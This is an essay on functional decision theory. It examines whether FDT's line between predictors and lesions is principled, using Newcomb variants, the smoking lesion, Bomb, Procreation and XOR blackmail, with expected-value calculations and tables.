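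Heighn, a blogger who defends FDT, replies in *the omnizoid heighn fdt debate 5* that the problem without the agent resembles the smoking lesion and the problem with the agent resembles Newcomb's problem, so the alleged discontinuity is just whether subjunctive dependence is present. Heighn says one can object to that, but calling it an implausible discontinuity doesn't add much. Heighn also denies that this example involves any subjunctive dependence, even when the agent looks at S.

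The reply usefully separates two objections that are easy to confuse, though a theory could be open to either without the other. One is that FDT's verdict changes sharply when the facts change only slightly. The other is that the fact responsible for the change is irrelevant to what one should do.

### Why a jump in the verdict is harmless

In response to the complaint about jumps, Demski argues that every theory of this kind has them. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has an expected value of 1, the agent should choose the second, and a tiny change in the problem can reverse her choice. This happens in CDT too, and nobody regards it as a defect of CDT. Suppose there is a small probability c that a machine will wait until the agent has chosen, and then put the million in box B if she took one box. With probability 1 − c, the contents are already fixed. A CDT agent gains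 $999,000 from one-boxing in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so her choice flips when c passes 0.1%.

A similar calculation works for FDT. Suppose that with probability r the predictor models the agent's reasoning, with 99% accuracy, and that otherwise he reads a gene that has nothing to do with her decision function. Let g be the probability that the gene leads him to fill the box. The expected values are:

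One-boxing: r × $990,000 + (1 − r) × g × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: r × $11,000 + (1 − r) × (g × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The g terms cancel, and one-boxing is better by $980,000 × r − $1,000. She should therefore take one box if r is above about 0.1%.

| Chance that the predictor models her | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$510 |
| 0.1% | −$20 |
| 0.2% | $960 |
| 1% | $8,800 |
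| 100% | $979,000 |

The advantage rises smoothly, but the choice between the two options switches abruptly at the threshold. Near the threshold, an agent who picks the wrong option loses a few dollars in expectation. The threshold also depends on the payoffs, so it does not mark a fixed point at which something becomes a predictor. If box B could hold only $10,000, the threshold for r would be about 10%.

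However, this calculation assumes that someone has already classified each predictor. It mixes a clear case of modelling with a clear case of gene-reading, while MacAskill's series contains single processes that are partway between the two. An agent could use r for her uncertainty about whether such a process models her only if there is a fact to be uncertain about. If the process is a borderline case, as when someone is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, more information wouldn't help her classify it.

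A better approach is to let dependence come in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest something like this when they write that a predictor's imperfect model leaves the interdependence "weakened, but not eliminated". Let d be the amount by which the probability of a full box rises when the agent supposes that her function returns "one box" instead of "two boxes". For their predictor d is 0.98, and for a process like the lesion it is 0. One-boxing is better whenever $1,000,000 × d is more than $1,000. If d rises gradually along the series, so do the expected values, and no tiny physical change has a large effect.

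FDT has no rule for finding d between the two ends, since it still lacks the theory of algorithmic similarity that *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls for. With these payoffs, the verdict flips at d = 0.001, very close to the lesion's end of the series. A theory of similarity would therefore have to be most precise about whether a crude process depends on the agent's reasoning slightly or not at all. The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 for a good simulation rarely matters to her decision.

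### Whether the factor behind the jump matters

The complaint about relevance is more serious, since smoothness wouldn't answer it. But FDT's defenders don't have to say that the presence of an agent matters. Suppose one clerk follows a list that tells him to fill the box whenever he finds S, and another has no list and works out what someone with S would conclude about the boxes. On the view that FDT's defenders should hold, only the second clerk's forecast depends on the agent's decision function. The forecaster's sophistication has little to do with this, since a machine that understands nothing can count as a predictor by running the agent's program, and a genius who looks up S in a table doesn't count as one.

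Bentham's Bulldog's lesion-checking algorithm, which harms anyone who has an otherwise harmless lesion, is a good test of this view because it falls in the middle of the series. Unlike an artery, the checker computes something, but its computation doesn't involve the agent's reasoning about whether to smoke. An FDT agent who applies the view consistently will therefore smoke.

FDT's advice reverses if the algorithm reads each person's brain instead of her arteries, predicts with 99% accuracy whether she would choose to smoke, and damages the health of those it predicts would. With the usual payoffs, an FDT agent now values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. FDT thus treats this smoking case like Newcomb's problem. This counts in favour of FDT's defenders, because it shows that their criterion depends on how the harm comes about, not on which famous case the story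 resembles.

In a less comfortable variant, a designer who wants to harm smokers works out that people with the lesion would reason their way to smoking. He then builds a machine that checks only for the lesion, because arteries are cheaper to scan than brains. The machine works exactly like the original checker, but he would have built it to look for something else if those people's reasoning had led them to refrain. An FDT agent who knows this should refrain, but she should smoke if the designer chose the lesion at random.

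So FDT recommends opposite choices for two identical machines, depending on what a designer, who may be long dead, was thinking. MacAskill could fairly say that this looks irrelevant to someone deciding whether to smoke. FDT's defenders would answer that the designer is the predictor and the machine carries out his instructions, just as Newcomb's predictor might send an assistant to fill the box. That reply seems reasonable for anyone who already accepts one-boxing. But it means the agent can't tell whether a process is a lesion or a predictor just by examining how it works now, and also needs to know its history.

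Bentham's Bulldog makes the point about relevance in another way, arguing that FDT would make it matter which of two perfectly correlated processes the predictor used. If a gene test and a simulation had always produced the same correct forecasts, an FDT agent would still take one box when the forecast came from the simulation and two when it came from the gene test.

Part of the answer is that the gene test could not keep such a record among FDT agents who knew they faced it. They would all take two boxes, so the test would be wrong about those with the "one-boxing" gene. If they didn't know which process the predictor had used, then by the earlier calculation a 0.2% chance of the simulation would be enough for them to take one box. The perfect record must therefore come from people who decide in some other way. But a single FDT agent could still be among such people, and she would have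 to think that she can be the first exception. An evidential decision theorist will say that she has no more right to think this about the gene test than a two-boxer has to think it about the simulation. The only reply is that her reasoning went into the simulation's forecast and not the gene test's, which is the claim in dispute.

### Verdicts that change more than once

Pragmatic FDT recommends what CDT does unless the agent finds a correspondence she can exploit. Its proponent accepts that this advice jumps, and that it can do so in several places. If the predictor goes by nationality, pragmatic FDT recommends two boxes. Scots who realise this collect $1,001,000 each, because the predictor still expects them to take one. If the predictor is a perceptive person with a good instinct for who will take one box, there is a real connection between the agent's reasoning and the forecast, but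 instinct is limited, and the recommendation is "usually" two boxes. If the predictor truly simulates the agent, the recommendation is one box. If she can also detect whether she is inside a simulation, she should take one box when she is simulated and two when she is real.

The agent goes back to taking two boxes at the end because she can now tell the simulation from the real choice. Her decision function therefore receives a different input in each, and she can choose the output for each. She takes one box in the simulation, the predictor fills box B, and she then takes both. But the predictor has made a false forecast, so he isn't reliable about agents like her. Neal makes the same observation about simulations that contain noticeable flaws. The predictor would be accurate again if he gave the simulation the same inputs that she receives in the real choice.

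The verdict on the perceptive judge is harder to accept. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is such a judge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and that the agent should pay the promised $1,000, but they don't describe the driver as simulating anyone. The agent knows whether she would pay once in town, and if she wouldn't, she can't promise honestly. Because she has already modelled her own choice, the driver only has to detect the result from her face.

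Any decent judge of character could exploit this, since people usually have some idea of what they are going to do. If that lets a judge be right 60% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing is worth $600,000 to an FDT agent and two-boxing $401,000. Two-boxing would be right only if the judge's success came almost entirely from signs such as age or dress, which don't vary with the agent's decision, because a dependence of 0.1% is enough to change the answer.

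At the simulator's end of the series, one-boxing may not need FDT to justify it. Neal holds that nearly perfect prediction of a person requires simulating her thoughts in detail, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulation would be conscious. The agent then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to fill box B. If each possibility has a probability of one half, and the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich, one-boxing gains $500,000 on average and costs $500, so even a CDT agent takes one box.

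Bentham's Bulldog rejects this argument on two grounds. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that she is real. Second, a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care how much money somebody else wins. Both points have some force, although the first assumes that an unconscious process could match a person's reasoning so closely, which Neal's functionalist would deny.

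If Neal is right about simulation, FDT and CDT both recommend one box when the predictor simulates a conscious person. They also agree about predictors who use categories if an FDT agent takes two boxes there, which Neal leaves open. FDT's advice would then differ from CDT's only for predictors in between, who track the agent's reasoning without creating another conscious reasoner. Neal thinks it is hard to say whether there are any such predictors. There surely are for simple agents, since a programmer can often prove what a short program will do without running it. For people, the best candidates are the driver in the desert and others who read what someone has already concluded about herself. FDT's definitions are also least clear for these predictors, because they neither compute the agent's decision function nor ignore it.

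### Five cases and four criteria

The table applies the criteria proposed so far to a simulator, a perceptive judge, a gene-reader, the lesion-checking algorithm and an ordinary lesion. "Yes" means that the process counts as depending on the agent. Under the commitment test, it does if binding her this morning would change the outcome, assuming that any examination takes place this afternoon. Under the source-code test, it does if different code from the start would have changed the outcome. The same-function test is Yudkowsky and Soares's strict definition, and the "Exploitable correspondence" column applies pragmatic FDT.

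| Case | Commitment | Source code | Same function | Exploitable correspondence | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes if exact; no answer for a near-copy | Yes | Yes, if the simulation is exact |
| Perceptive judge | Yes, if the commitment shows in her manner | Yes, if her reasoning shows in her manner | No if he reads her face; no answer if he roughly imagines her reasoning | Usually not | No |
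| Gene-reader | No | No answer until someone decides whether the gene is part of the code | No | No | Only if the gene is not part of the code |
| Lesion-checking algorithm | No | No, for a lesion in an artery | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary lesion | No | No, for a lesion in an artery | No | No | Yes |

The gene-reader's row covers only the case where the study behind the forecast did not rely on people who reason as the agent does. If it did rely on them, the commitment test would still give "no", because nothing she signs this morning can change a finished study. But an FDT agent would have the same kind of reason to take one box as she has to cooperate with a twin.

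The criteria differ most over the judge, who is the only one of the five predictors anyone is likely to meet. Part of the disagreement is factual, and an experiment could settle it. Researchers could secretly raise the sum in box A to $2,000,000 for half the participants, tell only those participants, and see whether the judge forecasts two boxes for them more often. If he does, he is picking up something that, unlike age and dress, varies with their reasons. The experiment would not show how closely his forecast follows a participant's reasoning when box A holds the ordinary $1,000, and even a very weak connection there would be enough that an FDT agent should leave the $1,000 behind.

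## Whether the line was fitted to the verdicts

FDT's defenders have proposed several criteria for when something depends on an agent's decision function. The criteria disagree about cases such as the perceptive judge, but they all put the simulating predictor on one side of the line and the arterial lesion on the other. A sceptic may suspect that defenders only propose criteria that give those two answers. The charge can be written as an argument:

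1. FDT's authors wanted a theory that recommends one-boxing and smoking before they had one.
2. FDT makes those recommendations only because of where the arrows in the dependency graph run.
3. No rule that is independent of the recommendations says where to put the arrows.
4. So the authors put the recommendations in by hand.

### Who makes the charge

Much of the evidence comes from papers that defend FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares ask early on how to square Gibbard and Harper's argument with the intuition that the agent who does best takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. They then offer FDT as the answer. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as solving the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an FDT agent needs different graphs for the two problems, and that nobody yet has a general method for finding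 the arrows in such graphs.

Critics have focused on FDT's lack of a method for working out its counterfactuals. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that without an account of these counterfactuals it is "completely indeterminate what follows from FDT", and calls the theory a promissory note. Bentham's Bulldog adds that nobody could supply a satisfactory account. Both conclude that FDT gives hardly any definite verdicts, which is a different objection from saying that its authors arranged the verdicts. MacAskill also objects that FDT recommends taking two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which, if he is right, is not the verdict its authors wanted.

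Schwarz holds that Yudkowsky and Soares began from convictions about cases, but his examples are blackmail, the twins and the transparent boxes, not smoking. The thing he calls "tailored to FDT" is the standard of success, since in his view FDT agents reliably do better only if "fair problem" is defined to suit FDT. He also notes that the standard theories rest on general arguments, such as representation theorems, as well as on cases, and he would like to know which of CDT's conditions on preference FDT gives up. An answer would give FDT some support that doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem.

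None of these critics states the whole argument. Bentham's Bulldog comes closest, when considering whether an FDT agent could ask what she would expect on learning her algorithm's output. Such an agent would take one box even if the predictor only read a gene, and Bentham's Bulldog objects that "FDT isn't supposed to say that!" Here a critic starts from a list of approved verdicts and rejects an account of dependence because it doesn't produce them. If defenders choose accounts the same way, the charge against them is fair.

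The lack of a general rule for drawing the arrows doesn't show that they were fitted to the verdicts. People could tell that cocks don't make the sun rise long before anyone had a general method for inferring causes. The argument works only if the wanted verdicts alone guide the arrows, but in the standard cases a difference between the predictor and the lesion guides them too. The predictor had to work out what the agent's reasoning would conclude, while the lesion developed without anything working that out. The charge is stronger for a near-copy of the agent, such as a brother who cares slightly more about fairness, because the facts there don't settle whether to draw an arrow.

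### Whether causal graphs are any better off

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT also takes its graph as an input. This doesn't answer the complaint that nobody can check FDT's arrows, since researchers can test causal arrows by experiment.

Some of FDT's arrows can be tested too. Sjölander proposes to score a decision theory by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow it, perhaps through education. A similar intervention could test arrows. Suppose researchers teach 1,000 randomly chosen people to leave the sure thousand (by taking one box and not smoking) and another 1,000 to take it. The predictors examine everyone afterwards. A fifth of people have the lesion, and 40% have the gene that one of the predictors treats as a sign of one-boxing. The researchers should find roughly this:

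| | Taught to leave the thousand | Taught to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes filled by a 99% accurate modelling predictor | 990 | 10 |
| Boxes filled by a gene-reader | 400 | 400 |
| Cases of cancer | 206 | 206 |

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) recommends randomised trials for the same purpose. Two people who disagree about Newcomb's problem could run such a trial together and agree on the results. So we can place these arrows without looking at the verdicts.

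However, the experiment can detect only an ordinary causal link between the lessons and the forecasts. Like the commitment test, it misses the arrows that only FDT has, such as those to a psychological twin or to a forecast made before the pupils were born.

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, doubts that causal arrows are always the easier kind to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma with an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls the copy than discover that the two run on separate computers. If the robot experiments by choosing its moves with a random-number routine in its own program, the copy runs the same routine from the same starting number, so the moves still match and the robot seems to have found a causal effect. If it tosses a real coin instead, and the copy doesn't see the result, the moves soon differ.

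Both experiments are sound, but they measure the effects of different changes. The coin changes one robot's move, while the routine changes what both programs do. The robot can't learn from the data which kind of change to imagine when deciding what to do. Demski concedes that arrows learned with ordinary causal methods might suit FDT only by accident.

Demski had also offered a more ambitious version of the parity reply, arguing that if physics is mathematics, then supposing that a physical event had gone differently means supposing a mathematical falsehood, so CDT needs a theory of counterpossibles too. A reader objected that we can change the state of a physical system at one moment and follow its laws forward, which is a well-defined procedure. Demski then withdrew the argument.

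MIRI's 2017 exchange *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* contains another defence of the arrows. An anonymous commenter tells Soares that people's decision theories are probably fine, and that people just fail to formalise problems containing very accurate predictors. On this view, standard methods give the right answer once someone states such a problem precisely, with the agent choosing between outputs of her algorithm. The arrows would then be part of the problem's description, as the payoffs are, and would need no special theory to justify them.

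Soares rejects this defence. Game theorists who know that two players reason identically still tell them both to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, while FDT recommends cooperating, so an accurate description of the players doesn't end the disagreement. Soares writes that how to set up the counterfactuals is "the very point under contention". He also says that any deterministic agent must consider acts it will not perform, so CDT and FDT agents both imagine impossibilities, and the dispute is about which ones they should imagine.

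The comparison with CDT helps FDT most here. No experiment shows that an agent should hold fixed whatever her act doesn't cause. Causal decision theorists defend that rule with arguments and cases, as FDT's defenders do theirs. CDT's advantage is that once researchers accept its rule, they know how to check its graph. They know how to check FDT's graph only in simple cases.

### Hard cases as requirements

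MacAskill complained that FDT recommends taking two boxes against crude predictors. Demski, who was sympathetic, replied as a designer, happy to treat such cases as extra requirements on a theory of logical counterfactuals rather than as objections to the project. If one account of these counterfactuals gives the wrong answer, another might give the right one. Researchers could start with strong predictors, which are easier, and look for ways to one-box more generally later.

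Philosophers often fit theories to judgements they already hold. In 1979 David Lewis defended his theory of counterfactuals by looking for a standard of similarity between possible worlds that would agree with the counterfactuals people already accept. Those were judgements about what *would have happened*, and a theory of logical counterfactuals could reasonably have to meet similar requirements, for instance that an exact copy of the agent would have answered as she did. But "the agent should take one box" is a judgement about what someone *ought to do*. If a theorist builds it into the counterfactuals, the fact that the theory recommends one box is no evidence for it.

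Yudkowsky and Soares treat FDT's verdicts as evidence, since they say their primary case for the theory is that it performs much better than its rivals in various dilemmas. They can't use the same dilemmas both to choose the arrows and to show that the arrows are right. Statisticians avoid the equivalent mistake by fitting a model to some of their data and testing it on the rest. FDT's defenders could likewise settle on a criterion using the standard predictor and the standard lesion, and then apply it to new cases. One possible criterion is that a forecast depends on an agent's reasoning if someone had to work out where that reasoning leads. It does fairly well on such a test. Under this criterion, an agent should smoke if an algorithm harms people after scanning their arteries, and refrain if the algorithm predicts their choices by reading their brains.

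Demski is also willing to revise the verdicts, and suggests that an FDT agent could take both boxes against a crude predictor. Adjusting a theory and one's judgements about cases until they agree is a respectable method, but nobody has written down the counterfactuals yet. As long as both the theory and the verdicts can still change, it is hard to see what case could count against FDT. Demski acknowledges the difficulty of specifying logical counterfactuals, and says it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.

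### Bomb

If FDT had been fitted to convenient verdicts, it should have few inconvenient ones, but it has several. The best known, from MacAskill's essay, is that someone should take a box she knows contains a live bomb. In this case, the last person alive must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains the bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb there if and only if the simulation took the right-hand box. A note explains that the simulation did so.

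MacAskill thinks she should obviously pay the $100. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring about should choose the act with the best result. But on the usual reading of the case, an FDT agent takes the box with the bomb. If her function returns "right", she loses $100. If it returns "left", the left box is almost certainly empty, and she burns only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. "Left" therefore does better in expectation unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $10²⁶.

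An FDT agent can avoid the bomb if the simulation did not include the note. In that case the predictor ran her function on a different input, so the bomb's placement depends on what she would do without a note, and once she has read it she can pay her $100 and live. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) deliberately rules this out. In its version the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the bomb, and the other box only covers her living room in glitter. The essay still holds that she should take the bomb, because she would have committed herself to doing so in advance.

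Other defenders also accept the result. Demski compares the objection to a gambler's complaint about losing an excellent bet. *Pragmatic FDT* recasts the case as one of ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only after predicting that the company will pay $100, and loses money if the company refuses. A company that always refuses is hardly ever attacked, but it loses its data on the rare occasion when the extortionist predicts wrongly. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that loss as a consequence of following a good policy.

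The same essay is less consistent elsewhere. It says the agent should ignore a correspondence and fall back on CDT when others use predictions to extort her, but it also says that a CDT agent in the ransomware case would typically pay. If she may drop a correspondence whenever acting on it looks bad for her, it is hard to deny that the line was fitted to the verdicts.

The Bomb case still counts against the idea that FDT's defenders choose their verdicts one at a time. MacAskill published it in 2019, two years after Yudkowsky and Soares published their paper, so they could not have designed the theory around it. Defenders could have made an exception for bombs that the agent can see. In most replies, they instead follow the principle to an unwelcome result, as Nozick's second kind of judge would.

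But Bomb is little help in judging the line between lesions and predictors, because the predictor ran a simulation and the arrow belongs there under every proposed criterion. The verdict is so hard to accept because the agent acts as if she hadn't seen the bomb. *Reframing* treats this as a separate issue from which counterfactuals to use. An agent could accept all FDT's arrows but still take what she sees as settled, and so pay the $100. Another could reject the arrows and rely on evidence alone, but choose from the standpoint she had before looking into the box, and she would burn. Someone can therefore accept the verdict in Bomb without having any view about lesions.

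### Procreation

Schwarz's case of the son whose father faced the same choice about having children and followed FDT, which he calls Procreation, is more relevant. Suppose that existing is worth $1,000,000 to the son and that the misery of having children would cost him $100,000. He thinks that if FDT had recommended against children, there is a 50% chance that he would never have been born. He compares:

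If FDT's output is "have children": $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $900,000

If FDT's output is "don't": 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

An FDT agent therefore has children, although he already exists and would be $100,000 better off without them.

The father, like a lesion, is a cause in the agent's past that the agent can no longer do anything about, and he is not a predictor. The definition of subjunctive dependence still requires an arrow to him, because father and son computed the same function. Someone who only wanted to separate predictors from lesions would have had no reason to draw that arrow.

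A defender might avoid the result by saying that father and son have different beliefs, so the function received different inputs. But two psychological twins also have different beliefs if their front doors are different colours. A defender who drops the arrow to the father for this reason must also give up the argument for cooperating with most twins. Defenders therefore aren't free to place the arrow in each case separately.

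One reader defended FDT in the comments on Schwarz's post. The reader argued that if each father's choice is certain to match his son's, every ancestor faced the same problem and the family could never have started. If the match is only likely, following FDT makes the son more likely to exist, so FDT comes out ahead. Schwarz answered that he had meant the second version. He could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it, since among people who actually exist, they are the miserable ones. Unlike Schwarz, the reader counts people who might never have existed. But the reader accepted the verdict and did not try to move the arrow.

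### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter, to the smoking lesion. In XOR blackmail, FDT's graph has an arrow from the homeowner's decision function to the letter but not to the termites.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance of termites and that the predictor is perfect. The possible outcomes are:

| | She pays if she gets the letter | She refuses if she gets the letter |
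|---|---|---|
| Termites (1%) | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites (99%) | Letter, pays $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Expected cost | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy by $990. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares explains that the agent chooses which column is consistent but cannot influence the row, so paying only ensures that the letter arrives when the house is sound.

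An EDT agent who has received the letter still pays, because paying is good news about her house. Before any letter arrived, she would have agreed that refusing was the better policy, and would have paid up to $990 to bind herself to it.

The commenter suspects that the puzzle only arises because the predictor is perfect. Soares replies that 99% accuracy is enough, and that 51% might be if termites are costly enough compared with the payment. With the amounts above, 51% is not quite enough, but at 52% an EDT agent holding the letter pays by a narrow margin. At 99%, she gives termites a probability of 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays, so she pays.

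The case doesn't rely on anyone's feelings about cigarettes, and it avoids the main defects of the lesion story. The homeowner can know all her own desires, so the tickle defence doesn't help EDT. Her beliefs about the letter are true even if everyone like her follows EDT.

The case shows less about FDT's arrows, because the arrow to the letter doesn't affect the verdict. If we erase it, paying only costs the agent $1,000 whenever a letter arrives, and she still refuses. A CDT agent, who draws no such arrow, also refuses. So the case can't support the predictor's side of the line, and Yudkowsky and Soares still need Newcomb's problem or the twins for that.

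The absence of an arrow to the termites affects the verdict. If supposing that she pays lowered the probability of termites by more than a tenth of a percentage point, paying would be worthwhile. Soares simply says that she clearly has no control over the termites, and few people would disagree. But an evidential decision theorist can agree without using a dependency graph, because the termites and her disposition to pay are uncorrelated until the letter comes, and the letter creates the correlation by selecting certain cases. In the same way, if a club admits only people who are rich or funny, all its poor members will be funny, even if wealth and humour are unrelated in general.

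The lesion is correlated with smoking from the start, because it causes smoking. Suppose an agent uses no arrows and asks only what she would expect on learning her function's output, given what she knew before receiving any letter. She refuses to pay the blackmailer and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But she refrains from smoking if people whose functions return "smoke" are more likely to have the lesion and she knows nothing more about how it works. She therefore gets XOR blackmail right without drawing FDT's line.

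An agent who conditions on her function's output rather than on her act can also deal with the Cosmic Ray Problem, another case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. In this case, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that she nearly always takes the dollar, she regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the dollar. But the ray is equally likely whatever her function returns, so an agent who conditions on the output takes the $100.

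So replacing the smoking lesion with these two problems, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, would remove the case that tests where FDT's arrows stop. Neal would keep the lesion, but says that someone who can sense whether she has a tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion situation.

The gene-reading version of Newcomb's problem may be a better replacement than XOR blackmail, because the agent has to be ignorant only of her genes, not of her desires. According to Bentham's Bulldog, an agent who goes by what she would learn from her algorithm's output takes one box here, while an FDT agent is supposed to take two. The problem therefore tests FDT's arrows without involving smoking. But people's intuitions about it are much less settled than their intuitions about smoking, so although it can show where the two theories disagree, it is less useful for deciding which is right.
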